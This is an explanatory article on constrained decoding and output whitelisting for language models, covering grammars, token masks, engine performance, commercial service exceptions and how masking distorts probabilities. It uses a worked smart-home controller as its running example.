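# Constrained decoding and output whitelisting as safety measures for AI systems

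## What does it mean to restrict an AI system's outputs?

Constrained decoding and output whitelisting limit an AI system to outputs that its developer fixed in advance. The developer defines this permitted set either as a plain list, which engineers also call a whitelist or an allowlist, or as rules that generate the list, and software prevents the system from returning anything else. Most developers restrict outputs because another program has to read them, and a program that expects a date or a product code breaks when it receives a paragraph. The same restriction also appeals as a safety measure, because a system that can return only a few known strings cannot issue a command that nobody anticipated.

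One example is a home controller in which a language model reads whatever a resident types and can answer only with one of four commands: LOCK_DOOR, UNLOCK_DOOR, HEAT_ON or HEAT_OFF. A short program then passes the command to the lock or the boiler. "It's freezing in here" should produce HEAT_ON, and "I'm off to bed, close up for the night" should produce LOCK_DOOR.

### How a language model produces text

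A large language model works on tokens, which Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, describe as its basic units: words, pieces of words or single characters. One model might treat UNLOCK_DOOR as four tokens and another as two. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of them, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a special token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product of these single steps:

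P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Decoding is the procedure for picking tokens, and it is separate from the model. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the same model continues the prompt "Once upon a time," with a young girl in a small village under greedy decoding, and with rivers that run backwards under a looser sampling setting. Constrained decoding also acts on this step, so, as *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) points out, it needs no change to the model or the prompt.

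Without a restriction, any token can come next. A model's vocabulary covers everything that Unicode can write, as Scotti and colleagues note, so the model can in principle produce any string. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a curly bracket, which an unrestricted model can produce at any point, even where it breaks the format. A developer can ask for the right format in the prompt and add a few worked examples, which helps, often a great deal. But Scotti and colleagues call such methods palliatives because they make errors less likely without ruling them out.

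### Four ways to describe a permitted set

The simplest way to describe the allowed outputs is to list them. *Structured Outputs*, from the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, shows a sentiment classifier that must answer "positive" or "negative". A list is also enough for the home controller. Lists can be very long. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), models extracting facts from text were limited to 2.7 million entity names and 888 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base.

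A regular expression describes strings by a pattern of sequences, alternatives and repetitions. vLLM's example is a pattern for email addresses:

```
\w+@\w+\.com\n
```

The pattern permits one or more letters, digits or underscores, then an @ sign, then one or more of the same characters, then ".com" and a line break. It covers infinitely many addresses, which no list could do, and excludes every address that ends in ".org". The home controller's four commands fit into one expression, `(UN)?LOCK_DOOR|HEAT_(ON|OFF)`, where the question mark makes "UN" optional and the vertical bars separate alternatives.

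A context-free grammar is a finite set of rules that build a string out of named parts, which may contain other parts. Formally it has four components (V, Σ, P, S): the named parts V, the symbols Σ that can appear in a finished string, the production rules P, and a start symbol S taken from V. A string is permitted if it can be produced by starting with S and replacing named parts according to the rules until only symbols from Σ remain. vLLM's documentation gives a grammar for a tiny fragment of SQL, the language of database queries. A query in it consists of a column to fetch, a table to fetch it from, and a condition that some column equals some number. The rule `column ::= "col_1 " | "col_2 "` lets a column be either of two names, and there are likewise two tables and two numbers. With two choices at each of four places (the column to fetch, the table, the column in the condition and the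 number), the grammar permits exactly 16 queries, so a list of 16 strings would do the same job. (The accompanying sample request asks for the username and email from a table called users, and none of those names occurs in the grammar.) Grammars become necessary when a part can contain itself. The rule `item ::= "x" | "[" item "]"` permits x, [x], x and so on to any depth, always with matching brackets, and no regular expression in the strict sense can describe that set. OpenAI gave this limitation as its reason for building on context-free grammars, using the example of a web page, whose elements can contain further elements.

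Developers of commercial applications mostly use the fourth description, a JSON schema. JSON is a text format for exchanging data as named fields, and a schema specifies which fields an output must have, of what type, and with what values. For the home controller it could be:

```
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "command": { "type": "string",
                 "enum": ["LOCK_DOOR", "UNLOCK_DOOR", "HEAT_ON", "HEAT_OFF"] } },
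  "required": ["command"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
```

The field "command" is an enum, a field whose value must come from a fixed list. Schemas can also contain free-text fields, which accept any string. This matters for safety because valid output can then contain any sentence. vLLM's example describes a car by brand, model and type. The type is an enum with four values, but the brand and model are free text, so two of the three fields can hold any sentence. A schema can also set looser limits than an enum, such as requiring a string to match a pattern or a number to stay within a range. OpenAI's developer documentation shows a temperature field that accepts values from −130 to 130. It also lists a limit of 1,000 enum values per schema, far fewer than the Wikidata list contains.

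The set of permitted outputs can change from one request to the next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* introduced grammars that depend on the input. For example, when a system must decide what "DC" refers to in a sentence, the grammar permits only the candidates for that mention, such as "Direct current". Of the 14 language tasks for which the paper provides grammars, 13 needed grammars of this kind. Similarly, a home controller could offer UNLOCK_DOOR only while the door is locked.

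### Speech grammars restrict the user's side

Voice-controlled systems used grammars long before language models did, but applied them to the user's input rather than the system's output. W3C's *Speech Recognition Grammar Specification Version 1.0* (2004) defines a notation for specifying the words and word patterns a speech recogniser should accept. Microsoft's *Grammars Overview* gives examples ranging from one-word commands such as "open" and "print" to whole sentences about booking a flight from Seattle to Denver. These grammars are mathematically the same as the ones above, since the W3C notation has the full power of a context-free grammar. However, a speech grammar for the home controller would contain phrases for the resident to say, such as "lock the door" or "turn the heating on", while a language model's grammar contains the answers the model can give and leaves the resident's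 wording free.

The two cases are more alike than this suggests, because the speech grammar also restricts outputs: it limits which sentences the recogniser can return. It can't stop a person from saying something else into the microphone.

### Where the restriction takes effect

A restriction can apply while the model generates text, after the text is finished, or when another program acts on it. Real products combine these approaches. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes systems with separate components for free generation, for constrained decoding, and for parsing and validation, and argues that the measured behaviour is a property of the whole stack, not just the model.

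The earliest approach was to check the text after the model had finished writing it. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024) traces the history through LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models. LangChain began with parsers that tried to extract a list or a set of fields from the model's output. It later added parsers that retry after a failure, in some cases by passing the error message back to the model. This approach works with any model, and the check can be any program, such as one that compares two fields or looks up a customer number in a database. But it cannot make the model comply. Each retry requires another call to the model, and someone has to decide how many to allow. In OpenAI's own tests on complicated schemas in 2024, an older model, gpt-4-0613, matched the schema less than 40% of the time, and a newer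 one that the company had trained on such schemas reached 93%. If failures were independent, one retry would reduce the newer model's failure rate from 7% to about 0.5%. They probably are not, since a model that fails on a schema once is likely to fail on it again.

Constrained decoding acts earlier, at each step of generation. Software uses a mask, a record of which tokens may come next, to exclude every token that could not lead to a permitted output. When OpenAI added this to the newer model, its score on the same tests rose from 93% to 100%. The method requires access to the token probabilities at every step. OpenAI's models did not expose these in 2023, so outside developers could not apply the method to them. OpenAI built it into its own service in 2024.

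The decoder uses only the text so far and the rules, and neither contains facts about the world. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a well-formed SQL query may therefore still be the wrong query, and a JSON response that fits its schema may still be false. Constrained decoding also removes evidence that something about a request was odd. When a model returns an apology instead of a command, a check on the finished text rejects the apology, but the developer can still learn from it. Constrained decoding prevents the model from producing the apology at all.

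The last place to restrict outputs is at execution, because a language model only produces text and a program must act on that text before anything happens in the world. In function calling, the model's output names one of the application's functions and supplies the values to run it with, and the application then runs it. OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes such a function for searching a shop's orders. Its schema uses enums to allow only one table, seven columns to return and six comparison operators. However, the column named in a search condition is a free-text field, and the value to compare it with can also be free text. The program that runs the search can check both against its own list. It also has information that the other two checks may lack, such as which customer has logged in. In the home controller, the program that operates the lock could refuse every string except the four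 commands, and accept UNLOCK_DOOR only while a resident's phone is in the house.

An execution check usually lacks the reason for the action, since the command LOCK_DOOR looks the same whatever sentence led to it. The check is also worthless if another route to the lock bypasses it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), excerpted for a computer security course in Levchenko's *CSE 127* (2017), calls the relevant principle complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

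### Why list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden

A developer could instead block a list of known bad outputs and allow everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder argued against this approach for computer security in general, advising designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", a rule they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Either kind of list will contain mistakes, but mistakes in a list of permissions are easier to notice. If something is missing from that list, the system refuses a legitimate request and users soon complain. A gap in a list of prohibitions lets the system do something it should have refused, and in normal use nobody may notice. Suppose the program in front of the lock works from a list of allowed commands and its programmer forgot HEAT_OFF. The heating stays on, and the programmer hears about it the same day. If the program works from a list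 of forbidden commands and the programmer forgot the one that resets the entry code, a burglar may discover the mistake before the programmer does.

Lists of prohibitions also tend to have more gaps, because the same harm can take many forms. Free text makes the problem worse, since a forbidden sentence has countless paraphrases. MITRE's *CWE-184*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers incomplete lists of prohibited inputs, and its recorded cases include an AI agent platform and a text-generation service. MITRE advises developers to use such lists only to spot suspicious activity, and to rely for protection on mechanisms that identify good input.

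The argument for listing what is permitted assumes that the mechanism can refuse. An execution check refuses by doing nothing when it receives an unlisted command. Constrained decoding on its own has no such default, because the decoder must produce a member of the permitted set even when none fits the request. Under vLLM's 16-query grammar, for example, the request for usernames and email addresses matches none of the permitted queries but still gets a valid-looking answer.

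## How does constrained decoding keep every output inside a grammar?

Constrained decoding uses a separate program, the grammar engine, which runs alongside the model and excludes every token that could not lead to a permitted output.

### One step of generation

Suppose a resident tells the home controller "It's freezing in here", and the model has not yet produced any tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only six tokens in the model's vocabulary can form part of a command: UN, LOCK, _DOOR, HEAT, _ON and _OFF.

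The engine keeps a parser state, a record of how far the text has got through the grammar. From this state it determines which tokens can still lead to a permitted string. Yongmin Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, give an exact definition. If s is the text so far, V the vocabulary and L the permitted set, the allowed tokens are

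A(s) = { v ∈ V : svw ∈ L for some string w }

A token v is allowed if the text so far, followed by v and some continuation w (possibly empty), forms a permitted output. Before the first token, A(s) contains UN, LOCK and HEAT. It does not contain _DOOR, which occurs in two commands but begins neither.

The engine turns this set into a mask with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The model has meanwhile computed a score for each token, and the engine replaces the score of every excluded token with minus infinity. When the decoder converts scores into probabilities, the excluded tokens get zero, and the allowed ones grow in proportion until they add up to one. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, give the formula for this masked distribution. With x for the input, it is

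P_masked(v | x, s) = P(v | x, s) / Z if v ∈ A(s), and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. With invented but plausible numbers, the first step for the freezing resident looks like this:

| Token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAT | 0.56 | yes | 0.933 |
| Turning | 0.25 | no | 0 |
| I | 0.13 | no | 0 |
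| LOCK | 0.03 | yes | 0.050 |
| UN | 0.01 | yes | 0.017 |
| all others | 0.02 | no | 0 |

Z is 0.56 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.60, so the probability of HEAT rises from 0.56 to 0.56 / 0.60, or about 0.933. The decoder then picks a token, most likely HEAT, and the engine updates its parser state. After HEAT, only _ON and _OFF can follow. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02, the mask raises these to 0.978 and 0.022. After HEAT_ON the command is complete, so the engine allows only the end-of-text token, whatever probability the model gave it.

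Multiplying the steps gives HEAT_ON a probability of 0.933 × 0.978 × 1, or about 91%. LOCK_DOOR gets 5%, HEAT_OFF 2% and UNLOCK_DOOR 1.7%. If the model had given the end token a probability of 0.70 after HEAT_ON, it would have produced exactly that command and stopped only 35% of the time without a mask. Most of the other outputs would have been sentences. Under greedy decoding, the masked controller returns HEAT_ON every time. Under sampling, it unlocks the door about one time in sixty when a resident is freezing, because the mask does not distinguish between permitted commands. Renormalising one step at a time also distorts the relative probabilities of whole outputs.

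The mask gives the model no information about the grammar, so unless the prompt describes the expected format, the model computes its scores as if it could write anything. When a developer supplies a schema, Anthropic automatically adds such a description to the prompt (*Structured outputs*, Anthropic developer documentation).

The guarantee follows from repeating this step. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) states that after every token, the text so far is the beginning of some permitted string. The engine allows the end token only when the text is itself a permitted string, so every finished output is permitted. The decoder cannot reach a dead end, because the text so far always has at least one permitted completion, and some token must lead towards it as long as the vocabulary covers every character.

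### Lists and regular expressions: a table prepared in advance

Computing A(s) directly is slow because it means trying every token in the vocabulary at every step. Yongmin Li and colleagues note that Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3's has 262,000. Engines therefore do as much of this work as they can before generation begins.

For lists and regular expressions they can do all of it. Every regular expression corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another as it reads characters. Each state stands for everything that matters about the text so far. In the home controller's automaton, the texts LOCK and UNLOCK lead to the same state, because only _DOOR can follow either. Before decoding starts, the engine goes through the states and records which tokens the automaton can read from each one without leaving the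 pattern:

| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| nothing | UN, LOCK, HEAT |
| UN | LOCK |
| LOCK or UNLOCK | _DOOR |
| HEAT | _ON, _OFF |
| a complete command | end of text |

During generation, the engine follows the automaton and looks up the mask for the current state. Xu and Bouyarmane credit Outlines, an open-source library, with establishing this approach in 2023.

Constrained decoding handles long lists of allowed outputs poorly because the usual method turns the list into one large regular expression, which takes longer to compile as the list grows. Xu and Bouyarmane point out that the 2026 edition of the American medical diagnosis codes has 74,719 entries, far above OpenAI's limit of 1,000 enum values, and that Google's Gemini fails at about 120. Their remedy is a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a path. For medical_billing, medical_coding and medical_records,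 the tree has one path for "medical_" and then splits into three branches.

Matching tokens to the trie is difficult because one token can cover several characters. The token "medical" moves seven characters from the root, and from there "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec" each lead into a different branch. Xu and Bouyarmane use the Aho-Corasick algorithm to search each path through the trie for all of the model's thousands of tokens in a single pass. They then store a mask at every point where a token can end. On a list of 10,000 strings, preparation took 40 milliseconds, and looking up a mask took 0.65 microseconds, the same as for a list of ten. Xu and Bouyarmane call the trie isomorphic to the smallest possible automaton for the list, but this is not true in general. For example, a trie would keep the endings of LOCK_DOOR and UNLOCK_DOOR on separate branches, while the smallest automaton would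 merge them. The extra branches use some memory but don't change any of the masks.

### Context-free grammars: a stack

A finite automaton cannot keep track of arbitrarily deep nested brackets, because it would need a new state for every level. Engines for context-free grammars therefore add a stack, a memory where the parser adds and removes items only at the top. The combination is called a pushdown automaton.

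Take the earlier rule for nested brackets, now with round ones, `item ::= "x" | "(" item ")"`, and a vocabulary that contains only x and runs of one, two or three identical brackets. The parser puts each opening bracket on the stack and removes one for each closing bracket:

| Text so far | Open brackets on the stack | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `((` | 2 | `x`, `(`, `((`, `(((` |
| `((x` | 2 | `)`, `))` |
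| `((x)` | 1 | `)` |
| `((x))` | 0 | end of text |

A precomputed table of masks would need a row for every possible stack, and there are infinitely many. But for most tokens, the parser can tell whether they are allowed without checking the whole stack. Once it has read the x and at least one bracket is open, `)` is always allowed and `x` never is. Only `))` and `)))` depend on how many brackets lie further down. The engine described in *XGrammar* (2024) therefore stores, for each parser state, the tokens that are always allowed, the tokens that are never allowed, and the few that depend on the rest of the stack. During generation, it checks only those few against the stack.

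*XGrammar-2* (Linzhang Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps this division but replaces the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, which tracks a set of partly completed rules instead of a single stack. The Earley parser works better when a grammar allows several readings of the same text, which can make the number of pushdown states grow exponentially. In the worst case, its running time still grows with the cube of the text's length (*Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*). An Earley parser also makes it easier to add rules while the model is writing. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) shows that, because new rules never invalidate an existing derivation, the engine can keep its record of the text and compute only what the new rules add. The engine can't use this shortcut when a rule is withdrawn, because the text so far may depend on that rule.

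Yongmin Li and colleagues removed the checks that still had to run during generation. They proved that the stacks on which the parser can accept a given token always form a regular language, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise them. For the token `))`, these are the stacks with at least two open brackets on top. Their method, Parser Stack Classification, builds such an automaton for every token and merges them all into one. During generation, the merged automaton reads the stack once to produce the complete mask.

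### Tokens that do not match the grammar's symbols

Grammars for programming languages and data formats are usually written in terms of symbols such as names, numbers and operators, rather than single characters. A lexer first groups characters into these symbols, and a parser then checks their order. The model's tokens have different boundaries because they come from statistics about text. In the output `{"command": "HEAT_ON"}`, one token may be `": "`, which ends one string, contains the colon and begins the next string. Another token may be only half of a field name.

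Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this mismatch the chief source of complexity in constrained decoding. They explain their solution with an invented language that has two symbols. Symbol B is an "a" followed by one or more "b"s, and symbol C is an "a" followed by one or more "c"s. The grammar requires them to alternate, starting with B. Suppose the model proposes the token "aba" at the start. Its first two letters complete a B, and the last "a" begins another symbol that could become either a B or a C. The grammar permits only a C there, so the engine allows the token and then excludes any continuation that starts with "b".

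Before generation starts, a tool called GreatGramma works out which sequences of grammar symbols each token can produce from each lexer state. Many tokens produce the same sequence, so the parser has far fewer sequences to examine than there are tokens. An earlier tool, SynCode, prepared a table for all sequences up to a fixed length, including those that no token can produce.

### Soundness and completeness

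An engine can go wrong in two ways. Let M(s) be the tokens that it allows after the text s, and A(s) the tokens that it should allow. The engine is sound if M(s) never contains a token outside A(s), and then no forbidden output can get through. It is complete if M(s) never lacks a token from A(s), and then every permitted output remains reachable. (Usage varies. Park and colleagues list the blocking of valid tokens among "soundness bugs", although in these terms it is a failure of completeness.)

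A sound mask can still do harm if it is incomplete, meaning that it blocks tokens the grammar allows. If a bug in the home controller's engine blocked the token _OFF, the only allowed token after HEAT would be _ON. A resident who asked to turn the heating off would get HEAT_ON, with no error message because HEAT_ON is a permitted command.

Such bugs occur in practice. Java's lexer rules normally group `>>` into one operator, but at the end of `List<List<T>>` the two characters are separate closing brackets. Park and colleagues acknowledge that GreatGramma would reject this valid code because its lexer always takes the longest match. In a test with only five hand-written programs per language, they also found that SynCode blocked valid tokens, and that XGrammar failed to compile their Java grammar and crashed or looped forever on Python and Go.

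Yongmin Li and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026. The JSON schema part tested whether engines accepted valid samples and rejected invalid ones. XGrammar handled 100% of these samples correctly, an engine called llguidance 99.9%, and GreatGramma and Parser Stack Classification 99.6%. Results on programming languages were less even. Formatron, another engine, accepted only about 67% of the SQL samples because it rejected a common way of renaming columns, and llguidance rejected the Go grammar entirely. The programming samples were all valid, so they don't test whether an engine allows invalid code.

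Both properties are relative to the grammar, which may contain mistakes. Yongmin Li and colleagues adopted an existing SQL grammar and found that it had no rule for NOT in conditions. Even a perfect engine using that grammar would have prevented the model from writing conditions with NOT.

### What it costs

Engines can do more of their computation before generation, when they prepare the grammar, or during it, when they compute a mask for each token. Park and colleagues measured the time taken at both stages on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python with 353 to 520 rules each. GreatGramma took 25 to 261 seconds to prepare a grammar, depending on the language and the vocabulary, and 5 to 32 milliseconds per token during generation. Outlines prepared the same grammars in under five seconds but checked every token during generation, which took 3 to 15 seconds per token. At 13 seconds per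 token, generating a 1,000-token program would take over three and a half hours.

JSON schemas are much simpler than programming languages, and current engines handle them with almost no slowdown. Linzhang Li and colleagues tested XGrammar-2 on a public collection of about 11,000 schemas. Preparing a schema took 5.4 milliseconds on average, and computing each mask took 126 microseconds. Without their optimisations, the engine computed each mask in 46 microseconds but needed almost five seconds of preparation. XGrammar-2 shortens preparation by computing the masks for most states only when the model reaches them, and by storing long repetitions, such as a string of up to 500 characters, in compressed form. In a complete function-calling system, with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, generation with XGrammar-2 came within 6% of the speed of unrestricted generation.

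| Engine | Grammar | Preparation | Time per mask | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Go, Java, Python | 2.4–4.9 s | 3.2–15.2 s | Park and colleagues |
| SynCode | Go, Java, Python | 9–54 min | 47–71 ms (Java and Python) | Park and colleagues |
| GreatGramma | Go, Java, Python | 25–261 s | 5–32 ms | Park and colleagues |
| llguidance | Java, SQL | not measured | 0.8–1.8 ms | Yongmin Li and colleagues |
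| Parser Stack Classification | Go, Java, SQL | 8–80 min | 2.3–2.6 µs | Yongmin Li and colleagues |
| XGrammar-2 | JSON schemas | 5.4 ms | 126 µs | Linzhang Li and colleagues |
| Trie | list of 10,000 strings | 40 ms | 0.65 µs | Xu and Bouyarmane |

These figures give only orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank the engines. Each paper's own engine does best on the measure that the paper emphasises, and results for the same engine differ widely. Yongmin Li and colleagues recorded 26 to 54 milliseconds per mask for XGrammar on JSON schemas, while Xu and Bouyarmane recorded about 6 microseconds on lists. Lists are easier than schemas, but differences in versions and set-up probably also contribute to a gap of several thousand times.

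The right trade-off depends on how often the grammar changes. A company that generates only SQL can prepare the grammar once, even if that takes over an hour and, as in the tests of Parser Stack Classification, up to 255 gigabytes of memory. An assistant that receives a different set of tools with every request needs an engine that starts within milliseconds. Anthropic's service keeps a compiled schema for 24 hours after its last use, so only the first request waits for compilation. Time per mask matters most when a server handles many requests together, because one pass of the model serves all of them but each request needs its own mask. Xu and Bouyarmane found that with 128 simultaneous requests, the model took about 10 milliseconds per step and llguidance added 3.7. Restricted generation can still be faster overall because it can finish in fewer tokens. In their tests with a list of 1,000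 tool names, it stopped after 3.2 tokens on average, compared with 8.7 for unrestricted generation.

### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order, so the decoder has no finished beginning to check. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) instead checks whether the remaining blanks can still be filled so that the whole text is permitted. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) describes a way to do this. The decoder collects all strings that match the partly filled text and accepts a proposed token only if the grammar permits at least one of them. If the home controller's model has already placed _DOOR at the end and proposes HEAT at the beginning, no command matches, and the decoder rejects the token. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via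 Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (July 2026) presents a method that applies the restriction to all positions at once in every round and guarantees a permitted result, but it covers only finite automata, not context-free grammars.

### Where commercial services make exceptions

The guarantee applies to text that the model finishes under a correct mask. Refusals take precedence over the schema in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, and both companies document other cases that the guarantee does not cover.

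The most common exception is probably truncation. Developers set a maximum number of tokens, and generation stops when a response reaches it. The text is then an incomplete string, such as `{"command": "HEAT_`, which the grammar doesn't permit as a full output. OpenAI also warns that its content filter can interrupt a response partway through. In JSON mode, an older feature that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, a model that hasn't been instructed to write JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the limit. The mask allows this because whitespace is valid between the parts of a JSON text.

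A parser will reject a JSON text that is missing its closing bracket, but truncation of a plain list entry is harder to detect. Xu and Bouyarmane mention a list that contains both "get" and "get_user". If the length limit cuts off "get_user" after three letters, the result is "get", which is a permitted output even though the model was still generating a different one. A bare number can likewise be cut from 100 to 10. The program therefore has to check whether the text is valid and why generation stopped, which both services report.

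Services also support only part of the schema language. Anthropic's service doesn't support schemas that refer to themselves, minimum and maximum values for numbers, or limits on the length of strings. OpenAI's accepts minimum and maximum values, except on models that a customer has fine-tuned. Requests return an error if they use an unsupported feature or if their schemas are too complex. Anthropic allows up to 24 optional fields per request, each of which roughly doubles part of the grammar, and stops compiling after 180 seconds.

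A range can also disappear from the mask without an error. Some of Anthropic's programming libraries convert a schema with unsupported constraints into one that the service accepts, then validate the response on the developer's side. A limit of 5 to 25 degrees on a heating target would then no longer restrict generation, and the model could produce 80. The library would detect the error afterwards, but a developer who sends the converted schema without the library doesn't have that check. An enum of the 21 whole numbers from 5 to 25 would put the limit back into the grammar.

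Another exception is that a grammar can cover only part of a response. In Anthropic's service, a schema for the final answer does not apply to tool calls, tool results, or the reasoning the model writes before answering. Developers have to restrict tool calls separately by marking each tool as strict, and one request can contain at most 20 strict tools. Restricting tool calls matters more for safety than restricting the format of the answer. If a developer restricts the home controller's reply to the resident but forgets to mark the tool that operates the lock, the grammar covers the harmless reply but leaves the lock commands unrestricted. XGrammar-2 offers a similar arrangement for engines that developers run themselves. The model writes freely until it produces a marker that names a function. The engine then enforces the grammar for that function's arguments, after which the model writes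 freely again.

Anthropic's service does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, which is a surprising exception because enums are the simplest kind of restriction. In Anthropic's example, the schema lists "Conversation topic 3" but the response contains "Conversation Topic 3". The response still completes normally, with no error or special stop reason. Anthropic says the change usually affects the first letter of a word after a space, so LOCK_DOOR is less likely to change than "Lock door". Suppose a smart lock's program locks the door if the command equals "Lock door" and unlocks it otherwise. The command "Lock Door" would then unlock the door. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when they compare values, and to avoid enum values that differ only in capitalisation.

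A program that acts on a model's output should confirm that generation ended normally, parse the text, and check every value against its own list of allowed values, including any range that the service could not enforce. OpenAI's documentation advertises structured outputs with the phrase "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses", but it also tells developers to handle incomplete responses in their code. For the home controller, the checks take a few lines of code, which should leave the lock and the boiler as they are if any check fails.

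## How much does restricting the output change the answers?

Constrained decoding can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the right one is permitted. One cause is that the mask checks only whether a token can lead to a permitted output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Another is that a strict grammar can prevent the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers.

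### How masking distorts probabilities

Suppose a different home controller has only two commands, LOCK_WINDOW and SECURE_DOOR, and a resident types "Lock the front door". The right command is SECURE_DOOR, but LOCK_DOOR would be a more natural name, so the model gives LOCK a probability of 0.9 as the first token and SECURE only 0.1. After LOCK, it gives the one permitted continuation, _WINDOW, a probability of 0.01. After SECURE, it gives _DOOR a probability of 0.9.

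| Command | First token | Continuation | Whole command | Share after masking | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCK_WINDOW | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9.1% |
| SECURE_DOOR | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10% | 90.9% |

At the first step, both tokens can lead to a permitted command, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. At the second step, only one continuation is allowed, and the mask raises its probability to 1, whether it was 0.9 or 0.01 before. Sampling with the mask therefore returns LOCK_WINDOW 90% of the time, and greedy decoding returns it every time. Without the mask, the model is ten times as likely to write SECURE_DOOR as LOCK_WINDOW. Sampling that kept this ratio would return LOCK_WINDOW with probability 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.090), or about 9% of the time.

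The correct shares are the model's own probabilities, restricted to the permitted set L and scaled up to add to one:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) / Σ P(y′ | x), where the sum covers every y′ in L

To generate from Q one token at a time, the decoder needs an extra factor for each token v that could follow the text s:

Q(v | x, s) ∝ P(v | x, s) × c(sv)

Here c(sv) is the probability that the model, writing freely after sv, would finish with a permitted output. In the example, c is 0.01 for LOCK and 0.9 for SECURE. Masking in effect sets c to 1 for every allowed token, so it causes no distortion when c is the same for all the tokens allowed at a step. This is roughly true of single-token labels such as "positive" and "negative", if the model is equally likely to stop after either.

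For a short list, a developer can avoid the problem by computing the probability of each whole string and choosing among them. A large grammar has far too many strings for this. Rejection sampling, in which the model generates unrestricted outputs until one is permitted, also gives exactly the right distribution. It would take about ten attempts on average for the two commands above, since their combined probability is 0.099, and many more where permitted outputs are rarer.

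### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, defined this problem and proposed the first correction that provably converges to the right distribution. To illustrate the distortion, they asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a restriction, the model got this right about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Eight of these 17 strings end in 1, but the model's success rate fell to 30%, because whenever its first digit was 0, the grammar allowed only 00000.

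Their algorithm, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), estimates c from its previous outputs. It starts with c = 1 for every allowed token, which is ordinary masking. After each output, it works backward through the text from the last token to the first. At each point, it multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the current estimate of c for that token, using zero for tokens that the grammar excludes, and adds up the results. The sum becomes the new estimate of c for the text up to that point.

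In the home controller, the first output would probably be LOCK_WINDOW. ASAp would then lower c for LOCK from 1 to 0.01, because only 1% of the probability after LOCK was on a permitted continuation. The weights for the next output are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for LOCK and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for SECURE, so LOCK_WINDOW's share drops from 90% to 8.3%. Once ASAp has also produced SECURE_DOOR, it lowers c for SECURE to 0.9, and LOCK_WINDOW's share rises to the correct 9.1%. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates of c never fall below the true values and approach them as the number of outputs grows, as long as the model always stops eventually.

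The tests of ASAp used the model Mistral-7B on 15 tasks that required string-handling programs, 15 that required formulas over four-bit numbers, and 6 that required parse trees of English sentences. Each method produced 2,000 outputs per task. ASAp's sum of squared errors from the target was 1.24 on the string tasks, compared with 2.26 for masking, and 0.80 on the formulas, compared with 1.85. ASAp did slightly worse than masking on the parse trees, but six tasks are too few to draw conclusions.

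Getting closer to the model's own distribution did not reliably produce more correct programs. On one string task, ASAp found a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 attempts, while masking found one in only 12. On another, masking found a correct program 363 times and ASAp found one 69 times. ASAp was still far from the target distribution on that second task, while masking happened to favour the likeliest output. Across all the string tasks that both methods could solve, ASAp's outputs were correct 73% less often than masking's. A perfect correction would only restore the model's own probabilities, so it would help only where those favour the right answer.

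ASAp is also slow, and on some tasks it had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. Its first output for each prompt is produced by ordinary masking, and its estimates don't carry over to the next prompt, so a home controller that answers each request once would gain nothing from it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp must come across each kind of error before it can correct for it. This works when a few errors account for most of the lost probability. When the loss is spread over many errors, ASAp is about as slow as rejection sampling, because the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text.

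### Faster corrections

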